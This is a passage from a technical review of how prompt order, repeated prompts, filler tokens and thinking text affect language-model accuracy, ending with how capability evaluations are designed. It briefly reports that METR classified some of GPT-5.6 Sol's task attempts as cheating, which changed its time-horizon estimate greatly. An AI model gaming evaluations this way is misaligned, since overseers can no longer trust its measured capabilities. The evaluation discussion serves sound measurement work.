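Ok and Lee tested 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on four multiple-choice reading tests. Average accuracy was 69.3 percent with the passage first and 54.5 percent with it last. Every model did worse with the passage last, and average accuracy in that order was about the same as with no passage at all.

Models may do worse with the passage last because they are less familiar with that order. If so, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, should widen the gap, because it probably uses more prompts with the passage first. But in nine pairs of models, the gap averaged 14.7 points before instruction tuning and 14.1 after. Giving the models five worked examples with the passage last raised their accuracy by only 3.1 points. These results make instruction tuning an unlikely cause, but the models may have learned to expect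 the passage first from their original training text, which both models in each pair share.

The models could also repeat the options exactly when asked, doing so 94.7 percent of the time when the passage came last and 93.5 percent when it came first.

Models that can draw on text in both directions had almost no gap, as the mask explanation predicts.

| Model | What each position can draw on | Passage first (%) | Passage last (%) |
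|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 21 models | Earlier positions | 69.3 | 54.5 |
| FalconMamba 7B | Earlier positions, through a running summary instead of attention | 74.0 | 55.2 |
| Flan-T5 XL | The whole prompt | 77.4 | 76.0 |
| Dream 7B | Both directions within a block | 79.6 | 78.1 |

Ok and Lee also report a gap near zero for older models such as BERT, which use the text on both sides of each word. But these models scored only 21 to 24 percent, no better than guessing among four options, so they would show no gap regardless of what causes it in other models. Flan-T5 and Dream are better comparisons because they do well on the tests, but their training also differs from that of the other models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask.

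Interventions on the same model avoid this problem. Ok and Lee first kept the passage at the start but blocked the options from attending to it. Average accuracy fell by 26.8 points to 42.5 percent, well below the result with the passage last. The six Llama models lost about 13 points on average, the same as when the passage was moved to the end. The 11 Qwen models lost 29 to 52 points. On a science test, Qwen2.5 3B scored 93 percent with the passage last but 24.5 percent under this intervention, so the intervention must have disrupted something else in the Qwen models as well.

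The opposite intervention copies the options' hidden states in the middle and later layers from the run with the passage first into the run with the passage last. This raised accuracy by 6.0 points on average. Qwen3 4B gained 16.6 points, nearly closing its 18.1-point gap, but the Llama models lost about a point on average. The Llama results support the mask explanation only in the first intervention.

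Repeating the options after the passage improved every model's score, by 8.2 points on average. The model can use the passage when it processes the second copy, as the mask explanation requires. But the second copy is also closer to where the model answers, which could also explain the improvement.

Another result suggests that the mask isn't the only cause. The mask hides the passage from all four options equally, but moving the passage to the end lowered accuracy by 22.4 points when the right answer was A and by only 9.9 when it was D. Ok and Lee suggest that D does better because it is closest to the passage. Option-letter bias is another possible explanation. A model that can't use the passage well may tend to choose D, which would make it right more often when D is correct.

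The gap also appears in a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash. When it answered immediately, it scored 87.4 percent with the passage first and 75.5 percent with the passage last. Even a late passage helped, since the model scored 66.4 percent with no passage. When it reasoned in writing before answering, it scored 92.9 percent with the passage first and 90.9 percent with it last, which reduced the gap from 11.9 points to 2. The written reasoning comes after the whole prompt, so the model can compare each option with the passage as it writes.

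Models also do better with the passage first when the question has no answer options. On free-answer questions from SQuAD 2.0, ten models averaged 61.2 with the passage first and 49.5 with the question first, on a 100-point measure of word overlap with the correct answer. The mask is a less obvious explanation here, because putting the question first lets the model use it while processing the passage, which should help.

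### Questions before and after an image

Seeing the question before an image may not help a model answer correctly. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti et al., 2026) compared prompts that put the question before or after the image. On NaturalBench, which gives credit for a group of questions only if the model gets all of them right, Qwen3-VL 8B scored 27.0 percent with the question first and 35.1 percent with it last. Four of the five models tested did worse with the question first, by up to 17.5 points on this benchmark.

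Putting the question first changed how Qwen3-VL represented the image. When the question asked whether an adult was chasing a child, vocabulary projection at some image positions produced words such as "chase" and "child", instead of the more generic words it produced with the question last. But with the question first, the last position attended only weakly to the question. On 150 questions that the model answered correctly only when the question came last, this attention peaked at 0.068 with the question first and 0.148 with it last.

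The researchers then used attention knockout to stop the last position from attending directly to either the question or the image. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on 250 pairs of an image and a yes-or-no question.

| What the last position could not read | Question first | Question last |
|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| Image | −9.6 | 0.0 |
| Random text of the same length | +0.4 | −0.8 |

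In both orders, the last position depended on whichever part of the prompt came just before it. The other part could still affect it indirectly. With the question last, for example, the question's positions can pass on relevant information from the image. But this experiment doesn't show that weak direct reading of the question causes the loss of accuracy, because before any knockout the model scored almost the same on these pairs with the question first (57.6 percent) as with it last (58.8 percent).

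Repeating the question after the image is a better test of the explanation. It raised Qwen3-VL's NaturalBench score from 27.0 to 35.0 percent, the same as putting the question last. On Winoground, a harder test of matching images with captions, scores were 22.3 percent with the question first, 31.8 with it last and 37.5 with it in both places. Adding up to 120 padding tokens did not help, and a short cue in place of the full question helped much less. Repeating the question was less effective in Qwen2.5-VL, which matched its score with the question last only when the image was repeated too.

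The last position can attend to the question in either order, so the mask can't be the direct cause of this failure. Instead, the model makes poor use of a distant question. Training may have caused this, since developers usually recommend putting the image first. Consistent with that explanation, Qwen3-VL scored 37.4 percent when the researchers repeated an image-then-question pair and 35.4 percent when they repeated a question-then-image pair.

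Gemma 3 27B is the only one of the five models without a gap. It is also the largest, and the only one that lets image positions attend to each other in both directions, so either difference could explain the result.

Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, found that accuracy was 6 to 26 points lower when the question and answer options came before the image than when the image came first. Copying hidden states from the image-first run into the image-last run restored accuracy when done in a narrow band of middle layers, but had almost no effect in early layers.

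Brief training on each test question also closed most of the gap between question-first and image-first prompts, without changing the mask. The training taught the model to match its own image-first prediction when the question came first. On one benchmark, InternVL2 8B's question-first score rose from 35.5 to 61.5 percent, compared with 61.6 percent for image-first prompts. The model may have learned to use the weaker order, or the training may only have given it the answer to that particular question. Testing the trained model on new questions would distinguish these explanations.

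### Repeating the whole prompt

A user who doesn't know which order is best can give the model the entire prompt twice. The model can then use all of the first copy when processing any part of the second. In the Mara example, the options in the second copy come after a complete passage whichever order the prompt uses.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested prompt repetition on seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February and March 2025. When the models answered without reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and never significantly reduced it. Their threshold for significance was loose, but chance alone would produce only about seven significant differences, some of them in the wrong direction.

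The gains from repeating the prompt were larger when the answer options came before the question, as the mask explanation predicts. The largest gain came on a task the researchers designed for the purpose, in which the model is given 50 names and must return the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite improved from 21.3 to 97.3 percent. When the prompt appears only once, the model processes the names before the question that makes their positions relevant. Repeating the prompt puts a second copy of the names after that question.

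Padding the prompt with periods to the length of the repeated prompt did not help, so the gain from repetition doesn't come from extra positions alone. A more direct test would repeat the prompt but block the second copy from attending to the first. If the gain disappeared, it would have to come from information the second copy gets from the first.

Repeating only part of a prompt is less reliable. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) reports that repeating the question alone made no difference on three text question-answering datasets. That is unsurprising if the question already follows the passage, because the model then has no new information to use when it processes another copy. Repeating the whole prompt also made little difference when models reasoned step by step, with 5 significant gains, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues point out that models often already restate the question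 at the start of their reasoning.

### The order of worked examples

Before models could follow instructions well, users often showed them a few solved examples, an approach called few-shot prompting. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models four labeled film reviews in all 24 possible orders. Depending on the order, accuracy on new reviews ranged from about 50 percent (chance) to over 85 percent. An order that worked well for one model often worked badly for another.

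The effect is much smaller in newer models. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters and the small commercial model GPT-5 nano, but no larger commercial models. Across ten random orders of the same examples, the standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 points, and was 2.3 for GPT-5 nano. The average corresponds to a gap of roughly 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders. Choosing different examples mattered only slightly more than reordering them, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

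The mask probably explains part of this variation. Each example can draw only on the ones before it, so moving an example changes its hidden states. Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, compared ordinary models with models that process the whole prompt in both directions. They took the test questions that a model answered correctly in most of 20 orders and measured the share it got wrong in at least one. On a sentiment task, the share was 58.4 percent for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters and 6.7 percent for Flan-T5 XXL. The difference was smaller on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the shares were 19.5 and 11.1 percent.

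The effect of the order of worked examples is not much like a timing failure. Each example is complete in itself, so the model can understand it without the later ones. The causal mask makes the model's internal states depend on the order, but that alone doesn't explain why one order gives better answers than another.

Many of the errors more likely come from biases toward particular answers. Lu and colleagues found that most bad orders made a model choose one label far too often. Correcting for this raised accuracy, although large differences between orders remained. *SMMILE* (2025), a benchmark of medical questions with images, also reports a bias toward the most recent example on 69 problems where at least one example had the same answer as the question. In both cases, the model has the information in time but gives too much weight to one label or to the most recent example.

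### The order of premises

Unlike worked examples, premises may depend on one another. If a prompt asks for G(F(3)) and states that G(7) = −2 before stating that F(3) = 7, the model processes the first statement without the information that 7 will matter. The causal mask could therefore make this order harder when the model has to answer immediately.

The best-known results on premise order come from models that wrote out their reasoning. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) asked models to prove a conclusion from rules such as "If A then B". When 12 rules were listed in the order the proof used them, GPT-4 Turbo gave a valid proof for 96.5 percent of problems, compared with 76 to 84.5 percent when they were in other orders. PaLM 2-L's success rate fell from 88.0 percent to as low as 57.5 percent.

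The causal mask is probably not the main reason the order of the rules matters here. If it were, models should do worst when the rules are in the exact reverse of the proof order, because every rule would then come before the one that supplies its starting point. PaLM 2-L did do worst in that order, but GPT-4 Turbo did better in it (84.0 percent) than in an order closer to the proof (76.0 percent). Both models also wrote their proofs after the entire list of rules, so they could draw on any rule at each step. Chen and colleagues observed that models tended to apply rules in the order given and invent facts when the next rule didn't yet apply, which looks more like a habit of following the text than a result computed too late.

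The researchers also reordered the sentences of school mathematics problems, which lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 94.1 to 85.0 percent. This drop probably overstates the usual effect, because they searched for orders that made a model fail and based the rewritten problems on those.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) reports that shuffling premises changed the accuracy of newer GPT models by at most 1.4 points. The premises described a line of up to 1,024 people with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and the question was about the people at the two ends. Both versions of each problem listed the premises in random order, so the result doesn't show whether these models would do better if the premises followed the order of the line. A model can also answer from a single statement about a person at one end, without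 working through the whole line.

Reasoning models are still somewhat sensitive to order. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) reports that order had significant effects on every type of logic problem tested. In one type, shuffling the statements helped, which the attention mask gives no reason to expect. Shuffling apparently helped by separating related statements that had misled the models when placed together.

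Models also don't need to represent every order in the same way. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 small models problems like the one with F and G. The models that solved more of them had hidden states that differed more clearly between orders, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.86. A difference in hidden states is therefore not by itself evidence of a failure, though these correlations don't show that tracking the order helps.

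### Wording and format

Changing the wording of a prompt can matter more than changing its order. When Jiang and Zhai rewrote "Amy is in front of Bob" as "Bob is behind Amy" throughout, accuracy fell by a further 9.1 points in GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points in GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The WikiProfile tests showed no significant effect of wording on recall, but they varied only the style of the questions, whereas Jiang and Zhai's rewording requires the model to convert one relation into its opposite.

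Changing "in front of" and "behind" to "left" and "right" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 93.1 to 70.9 percent. The model answered "yes" to 78 percent of the questions with the new words, although "yes" was correct for only half. Since the problems were otherwise the same, the new words most likely biased the model toward "yes".

Reasoning removed nearly all the effect of rewording in GPT-5.4. Without reasoning, the model scored 77.1 percent on the original problems and 82.6 percent on the reworded ones. At high reasoning effort, it scored 99.9 and 99.4 percent. Written reasoning can help a model convert an unfamiliar phrase as well as recover a result computed too late, so the improvement doesn't show that timing caused the original errors.

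The effects of formatting changes, such as different punctuation, spacing or labels, are even harder to explain by the mask, because these changes leave the information in the same order. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues showed that such changes could greatly affect accuracy. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) suggests that larger models and instruction-tuned ones are less sensitive to the prompt. Sensitivity also fell substantially when the prompt included one worked example. The example shows the model what kind of answer the prompt calls for, so much of the remaining sensitivity probably comes from poor cues rather than from information that arrives too late.

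## Giving the model more tokens before it answers

A model sometimes answers better when meaningless text, called filler tokens, comes between the question and the answer. The filler might be a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. It contains no facts or worked steps, so it can help separate two benefits of thinking, the extra computation and the content of the words.

### What an extra token adds

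A filler token placed after a question gives the model one more position where it can use the whole question. The model can work at many such positions in parallel, but in a model with L layers, the longest chain of computation stays L layers long no matter how many filler tokens there are. If the model instead writes t tokens of its own before answering, each one is fed back in at the first layer, so the chain can be up to (t + 1) · L layers long.

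Filler tokens can't return a late result to earlier layers the way writing the result out does. If a model identifies Lennon in too late a layer to look up his spouse, filler can help only by giving the model extra positions that let it identify him in an earlier layer.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that if the amount of filler grows as a power of the input length, an idealized transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Written steps can take a model beyond that class. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that a transformer with no limit on the number of written steps can simulate any Turing machine, because the tokens record the history of the computation. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) also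 describes filler as strictly less powerful than written reasoning.

Filler can also make up for the causal mask. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a masked transformer can reproduce the output of an unmasked one with the same number of layers, L, on an input of n tokens if L · n blank tokens follow the input. For a 10-token question and a 32-layer model, that is 320 blank tokens. The construction divides the blank tokens into blocks of n, and each block attends to the whole block before it, one layer down. Filler can therefore in principle replace a second reading of the prompt, although a trained model may not use it that way.

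### Early tests

Tests of Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 found no benefit from filler tokens on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) asked whether transformers could not use filler or had not learned to. They trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters to decide whether any three items in a list of number tuples sum to zero modulo 10. On lists of 12, the version trained with dots before the answer reached 100 percent accuracy, while the version without dots reached 66 percent, close to chance, despite training for five times as many passes over the data.

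The model learned to use the dots only when its training also included written solutions made of steps it could carry out in parallel, such as adding every pair of items. When each written step depended on the result of an earlier one, training on the solutions did not help it use the dots. Pfau and colleagues concluded that current commercial models were unlikely to benefit, but that larger ones might if their training text contained enough solutions with parallel steps.

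### Filler or another copy of the problem

Later commercial models do benefit from extra tokens, without special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, December 2025) tested models answering immediately on generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations and on 907 mostly easy competition problems. After ten worked examples, the model saw the problem once, several times, or once followed by a count to 100 or 300. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models.

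| Model | Arithmetic, once | Ten copies | Filler to 100 | Competition, once | Five copies | Filler to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 51.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0 | 54.7 | 52.2 | 37.0 | 42.3 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 60.3 | 56.8 | 39.4 | 46.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 68.3 | 31.8 | 46.1–47.1 | 53.7 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 29.1 |
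| Qwen3 235B | 16.2 | 15.5 | 15.0 | 31.6 | 35.8 | 32.7 |
| GPT-4 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 10.3 | 16.6 | 16.5 | 16.9 |

The prompt told the model that filler would give it extra space to process the problem, and that wording alone might have improved accuracy. Greenblatt tested this with Opus 4.5 on the competition problems and found that the gain came from the filler itself. When the prompt promised filler but contained none, accuracy was 45.8 percent, about the same as with neither. With filler but no explanation, it was 50.4 percent. Dots and placeholder Latin worked about as well as counting.

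Copies and filler both add positions, but only copies let the model read the problem again. The two effects are easiest to separate in GPT-5.2, which gained 8.3 points on arithmetic from copies and only 1.2 from filler. The gain from filler could easily be due to chance, so most of the gain from copies probably came from the second reading. Leviathan and colleagues similarly found that padding with periods did not reproduce the benefit of repeating a prompt.

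The two Claude models gained about as much from filler as from copies. Extra positions are enough to explain their results, but the models may also use filler to reprocess the problem, as Merrill and Sabharwal's construction allows. Greenblatt chose the amounts of filler and the numbers of copies by how well they worked in Claude models, and did not make the filler and the copies the same length. A better comparison would replace the extra copies with a different problem of the same length. If the gain remained, a second reading of the original problem would not be necessary to produce it.

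Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score fell to 31.8 percent with filler, which is harder to interpret because filler improved its score on the competition problems. In the multi-hop test, Greenblatt counted Gemini's responses as wrong if they contained reasoning, which was forbidden, and some amounts of filler and repetition made such responses much more common. If he scored the arithmetic problems the same way, the fall may partly reflect more responses with reasoning rather than worse arithmetic.

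Neither set of problems depends much on stored facts, but the multi-hop questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* do. Repeating the question helped about as much as adding filler, and accuracy on two-hop questions rose smoothly with the amount of either. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro was right 20 percent of the time without filler and 80 percent with it. Since filler adds no layers, the extra positions may have let the model finish the sum at an early enough layer to look up the element. That would fix a timing failure, but filler could also have made the recall or the addition more reliable without making either happen earlier.

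Repeating the question probably also helps the model recognize the task, a benefit unrelated to timing. When Opus 4.5 had to add two facts and saw no worked examples, five copies of the question raised its accuracy from 64.7 to 84.7 percent. Adding ten worked examples to the copies raised it only to 85.7 percent, so the copies almost fully substituted for examples that show the model what kind of answer to give.

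### What happens at the filler positions

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) studied the internal computation of two large open models as they used filler tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent without filler and with a helpful amount of it.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one recalled fact | 54 → 72 | not reported |
| Add two recalled facts | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
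| Give a letter of a name that the model must first recall | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve a chain of equations given in the prompt | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

The largest gain was on the equations, which need no stored facts. Filler placed before the question did not help on these tasks. This is the expected result if the model uses filler to work on the question, because the mask prevents those positions from attending to the question.

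Brauer and colleagues applied vocabulary projection to the filler positions to see what they contained. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number was easiest to read at the early filler positions and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. On the equations, the intermediate values emerged in the same order across layers as they did without filler, but at many positions instead of one. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler thus seems to spread a single pass across more positions without starting a new one.

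The model also uses what these positions contain. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied what attention reads at the filler positions from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the second run's possible outputs, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases. For sums of two facts, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable produced 93 percent of the effect of copying all the filler positions.

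In wrong answers, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model had retrieved the facts but failed to combine them. This could be a timing failure, if the numbers emerged too late for the layers that add, or a mistake in addition. Comparing the layers at which the numbers appear in right and wrong answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

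In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 recent models on arithmetic and on multiplying four-digit numbers. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised Opus 4.5's multiplication accuracy from 71.8 to 80.7 percent, while repeating it before the question gave 73.4 percent. This agrees with Brauer and colleagues. But in Qwen3 235B, without worked examples, using counting as filler raised accuracy from 57.3 to 60.9 percent, and there was still a gain when the filler positions could not attend to anything before them and so could not have been processing the question. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributes its attention.

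Filler can also change the format of a model's response. In Qwen3.5 397B, filler lists of animals or fruits cut multiplication accuracy from 90.6 percent to almost nothing because the model stopped giving short answers. Opus 4.6 apparently gained 30 points on arithmetic from counting, but when told to count, it showed visible reasoning in about 90 percent of its responses, and the figure excludes those. The remaining problems may have been easier than average. A change in accuracy with filler is therefore evidence about computation only if the response format and the problems stay the same.

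### Thinking text with no content

Most of these tests involve some calculation, but in *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that mostly need one stored fact. They used models whose thinking they could switch on and off. The questions were SimpleQA-Verified, a benchmark of 1,000 short factual questions, about 90 percent of which take a single step, and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels.

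In the main experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash thought about a question, then answered again after its reasoning was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on the first attempt rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent with the repeated phrase on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions. With its own reasoning, the model scored 27.9 and 56.9 percent on slightly smaller sets of the same questions. The repeated phrase therefore produced roughly three-quarters of the gain from thinking on SimpleQA-Verified and almost nine-tenths on EntityQuestions.

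Part of that gain could come from the thinking mode itself, since training may have made the model answer better whenever thinking is on. To control for this, Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with a single "Let me think." This did consistently worse than the full-length version, so the number of tokens matters. They call this effect a computational buffer, meaning that the model uses the extra tokens for computation that does not depend on their content.

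The picture changes when the model gets several attempts. Gekhman and colleagues measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, for every k up to 100. To sum up the benefit of a method, they averaged its relative improvement, giving larger k more weight:

Ω = Σ k · (on(k) − off(k)) / off(k), divided by Σ k

Here off(k) is pass@k without thinking and on(k) is pass@k with the method being tested. By this measure, no amount of dummy text matched real thinking. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of dummy text grew until the input reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. If recall only needed more tokens, adding them might stop helping at some point, but it should not make recall worse.

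In one of their examples, the model had to say when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without thinking, it answered 2019. It gave the correct year, 2018, after thinking and after dummy text of similar length, but not after the single sentence. Its reasoning had only restated the question and planned a web search that it could not run. This suggests that the extra tokens helped regardless of their content, but because the two candidate answers were neighboring years, a small disturbance could also have changed the answer.

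### Recalled facts as cues

The rest of the benefit comes from what the model writes. Its reasoning about these questions rarely contained a chain of logical steps. More often it listed possible answers or recalled related facts. Gekhman and colleagues tested whether those facts help, in these steps:

1. A language model extracts the facts from the reasoning.
2. It removes those that only repeat the question.
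3. It removes any fact that links the correct answer, or the answer the model gave, to the question.
4. The original model answers again with the remaining facts, either as extra context with thinking off or in place of its reasoning.
5. As a control, it answers with meaningless text of the same length as the facts.

The facts worked better than the meaningless text in both versions and on both sets of questions. On EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning with the facts worked as well as full thinking and used far fewer tokens. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, after the psychological theory that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to retrieve.

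The filter allows facts that mention the answer without connecting it to the question, so the list can still include the right name. When a stricter filter removed every mention of the answer, the facts helped less, but still clearly more than meaningless text. Some of the benefit therefore comes from seeing the answer among the candidates, which makes the task closer to recognition than recall.

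Related facts can also turn the question into a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning first. When it did reason, it listed all ten kings, and the filter removed the tenth. The model correctly named Birendra when given the other nine, but named the seventh king when given meaningless text of the same length. The list lets the model continue a familiar sequence, which may be much easier than recalling a king by number. The model had this fact but needed a better cue, and the example gives no sign that the fact emerged too late.

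Because the model produces these facts itself, some are false. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini check each fact with web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4 percent of the time when all the recalled facts were true and 26.4 percent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent.

Much of this gap is probably due to the difficulty of the questions, since a model that knows little about a subject will get both the related facts and the answer wrong. To allow for this, the researchers compared the two kinds of reasoning within each question and fitted a line predicting accuracy with false facts from accuracy with true ones. The slope was 0.84 on one set and 0.86 on the other, which they take as a sign that false facts do harm. But some of the accuracies come from as few as ten attempts, and random error in the accuracy with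 true facts pulls the slope below 1 even if false facts do no harm.

The simulation of selecting better reasoning gives a more direct estimate because it averages over the same questions each time. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was 30.2 percent when the reasoning contained any facts and 31.3 percent when all of them were true. On EntityQuestions, it was 58.4 and 59.8 percent. The first figure in each pair includes reasoning with only true facts, so the full difference between that reasoning and reasoning with a false fact must be larger than 1.1 and 1.4 points. It is still probably much smaller than the raw gaps of 15 and 39 points.

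### How much of the gain from thinking points to timing

When dummy text corrects an answer, the correction can't come from feeding a late layer's result back in at the first layer, because the text is the same whatever the model has computed. Dummy text reproduces a large share of the gain on single facts, so that share is poor evidence that those facts emerge at too high a layer. It fits better with a shortage of positions that can draw on the complete question. In the Pennington question, the model processes her name before the words about the Hall of Fame, so only the last few positions can combine the two, and dummy text adds hundreds more. This shortage would resemble what happens in prompts that put the passage after the answer options.

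An experimenter could test this explanation by blocking the dummy text from attending to the question, as Baherwani and colleagues did for multiplication. If the gain on factual questions remained, it would have to come from a change in the model's mode or attention, and would not be evidence about timing.

Extra attempts also explain part of the gain, since a model that lists five possible answers and picks one has had more than one try. But thinking still did better than answering immediately when both had 100 attempts, so it helps the model reach some answers that repeated guessing rarely finds. Gekhman and colleagues also found no sign that thinking helped more on questions labeled as complex than on simple ones, although there were few complex questions and the estimates were imprecise. For single facts, the rest of the gain therefore more likely comes from better cues than from real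 inference.

The results were different in Greenblatt's multi-hop test, where questions take several steps. Filler tokens left most errors in place even for strong models, while written reasoning removed nearly all of Opus 4.5's errors. Too few layers would explain this gap between filler and reasoning, which is the part of the gain that best supports the timing explanation. But writing down an intermediate result also turns it into an input token, and the second step may need it in that form even if the model computed it early enough.

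The same caution applies to WikiProfile, where thinking recovered many of the facts that models encoded but could not recall directly. The models could evidently retrieve these facts, but each recovery could be due to extra positions, a related fact that served as a cue, or a candidate answer that the model recognized only after writing it down. To separate these explanations for a two-hop question, an experimenter could insert filler, a true but unhelpful fact about "Imagine", or the name John Lennon before the answer, keeping the three texts equal in length. If only the name helped, extra computation and general cues would be unlikely explanations, and layer-by-layer measurements could then show whether the model had represented Lennon too late or in the wrong form.

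## How capability evaluations can separate missing knowledge from failed access

A typical capability evaluation asks a model questions and reports the share it answers correctly. The score also depends on the prompt, the number of tokens the model may use, the number of attempts, the tools and any extra training. Repeating the question, adding filler tokens or letting the model think before it answers can each raise the score without supplying new facts, so a low score alone can't show that the model lacks knowledge.

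### Latent capability as a measured quantity

Write S(c) for the score a model would average under conditions c. Let the admissible set A contain every set of conditions the evaluator is willing to allow. Latent capability is the best score within that set:

L(A) = max S(c), over all c in A

A single test uses one set of conditions, so its average score is only a lower bound on L(A). An untried prompt or a larger token budget might do better. Luck can push an observed score above L(A), especially when an evaluator tries many conditions and reports the best result. If a model has a 50 percent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the best of 20 independent runs will average about 59 percent. Choosing the conditions on one set of questions and reporting the score on another removes this bias.

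Latent capability is meaningful only if the admissible set is limited. Otherwise, a prompt could contain the answers or fine-tuning could teach them, and every model would score 100 percent. Allowing unlimited attempts has nearly the same effect. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines the capability boundary as the problems a model can solve at least once under unlimited resampling. A model that samples from its full distribution gives every token some probability, so it would eventually produce any answer that fits within its output limit. On a four-option question, random guessing finds the right answer within ten attempts 94 percent of the time. The evaluator therefore has to fix the number of attempts and decide who picks the final answer.

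Capability evaluations also need to limit tools. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) studied scaffolds, the programs that supply a model with prompts and tools and organize its calls. On tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, the strongest scaffolds used code based on regularities in the benchmark to solve predictable parts of the problems without the model. This is a legitimate way to build a product, but the resulting score doesn't measure the model alone.

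### How much the conditions change the score

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models, from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.4, far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. Raising the token budget from a typical published level to the full amount increased scores by 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and by 11.7 points on FrontierMath, though the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a test of clinical reasoning, the gain was 0.3 points.

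On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit repeatedly added 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 when they did not. Even without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its submissions was correct, so a model could get credit without identifying which of its answers was right. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks.

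To exclude lucky successes, they counted a model as able to solve a task only if it did so in at least two of five runs. This works well for open-ended questions. With one answer per run, a model whose guesses each had a 2 percent chance of being right would pass only 0.4 percent of the time. On four-option questions, however, a model guessing at random would pass 37 percent of the time.

The choice of scaffold can matter even more. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best and worst differed by 28 points on the harder tasks, or by 14 points if attempts affected by a software defect are counted as failures rather than excluded. The simplest scaffold also had different tools, which may explain part of the difference. Stronger models did not consistently depend less on the scaffold, contrary to Starace's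 expectation. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 33 percent on a software engineering benchmark with a simple scaffold and 62.2 percent with the best public one.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts that METR classified as cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher estimate is beyond the range METR considers reliable.

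### A sequence of tests

To find out why a model failed, an evaluator can add help in stages, starting with changes that supply little information and ending with new training. A higher score alone doesn't identify the cause, so at each stage the evaluator uses a control to check whether something other than better access produced the gain.

| Step | What a gain suggests | What else could explain it | Control |
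|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for each component fact alone | The model stores the facts but fails to combine them | Lucky guesses | Require open answers and a majority of several attempts |
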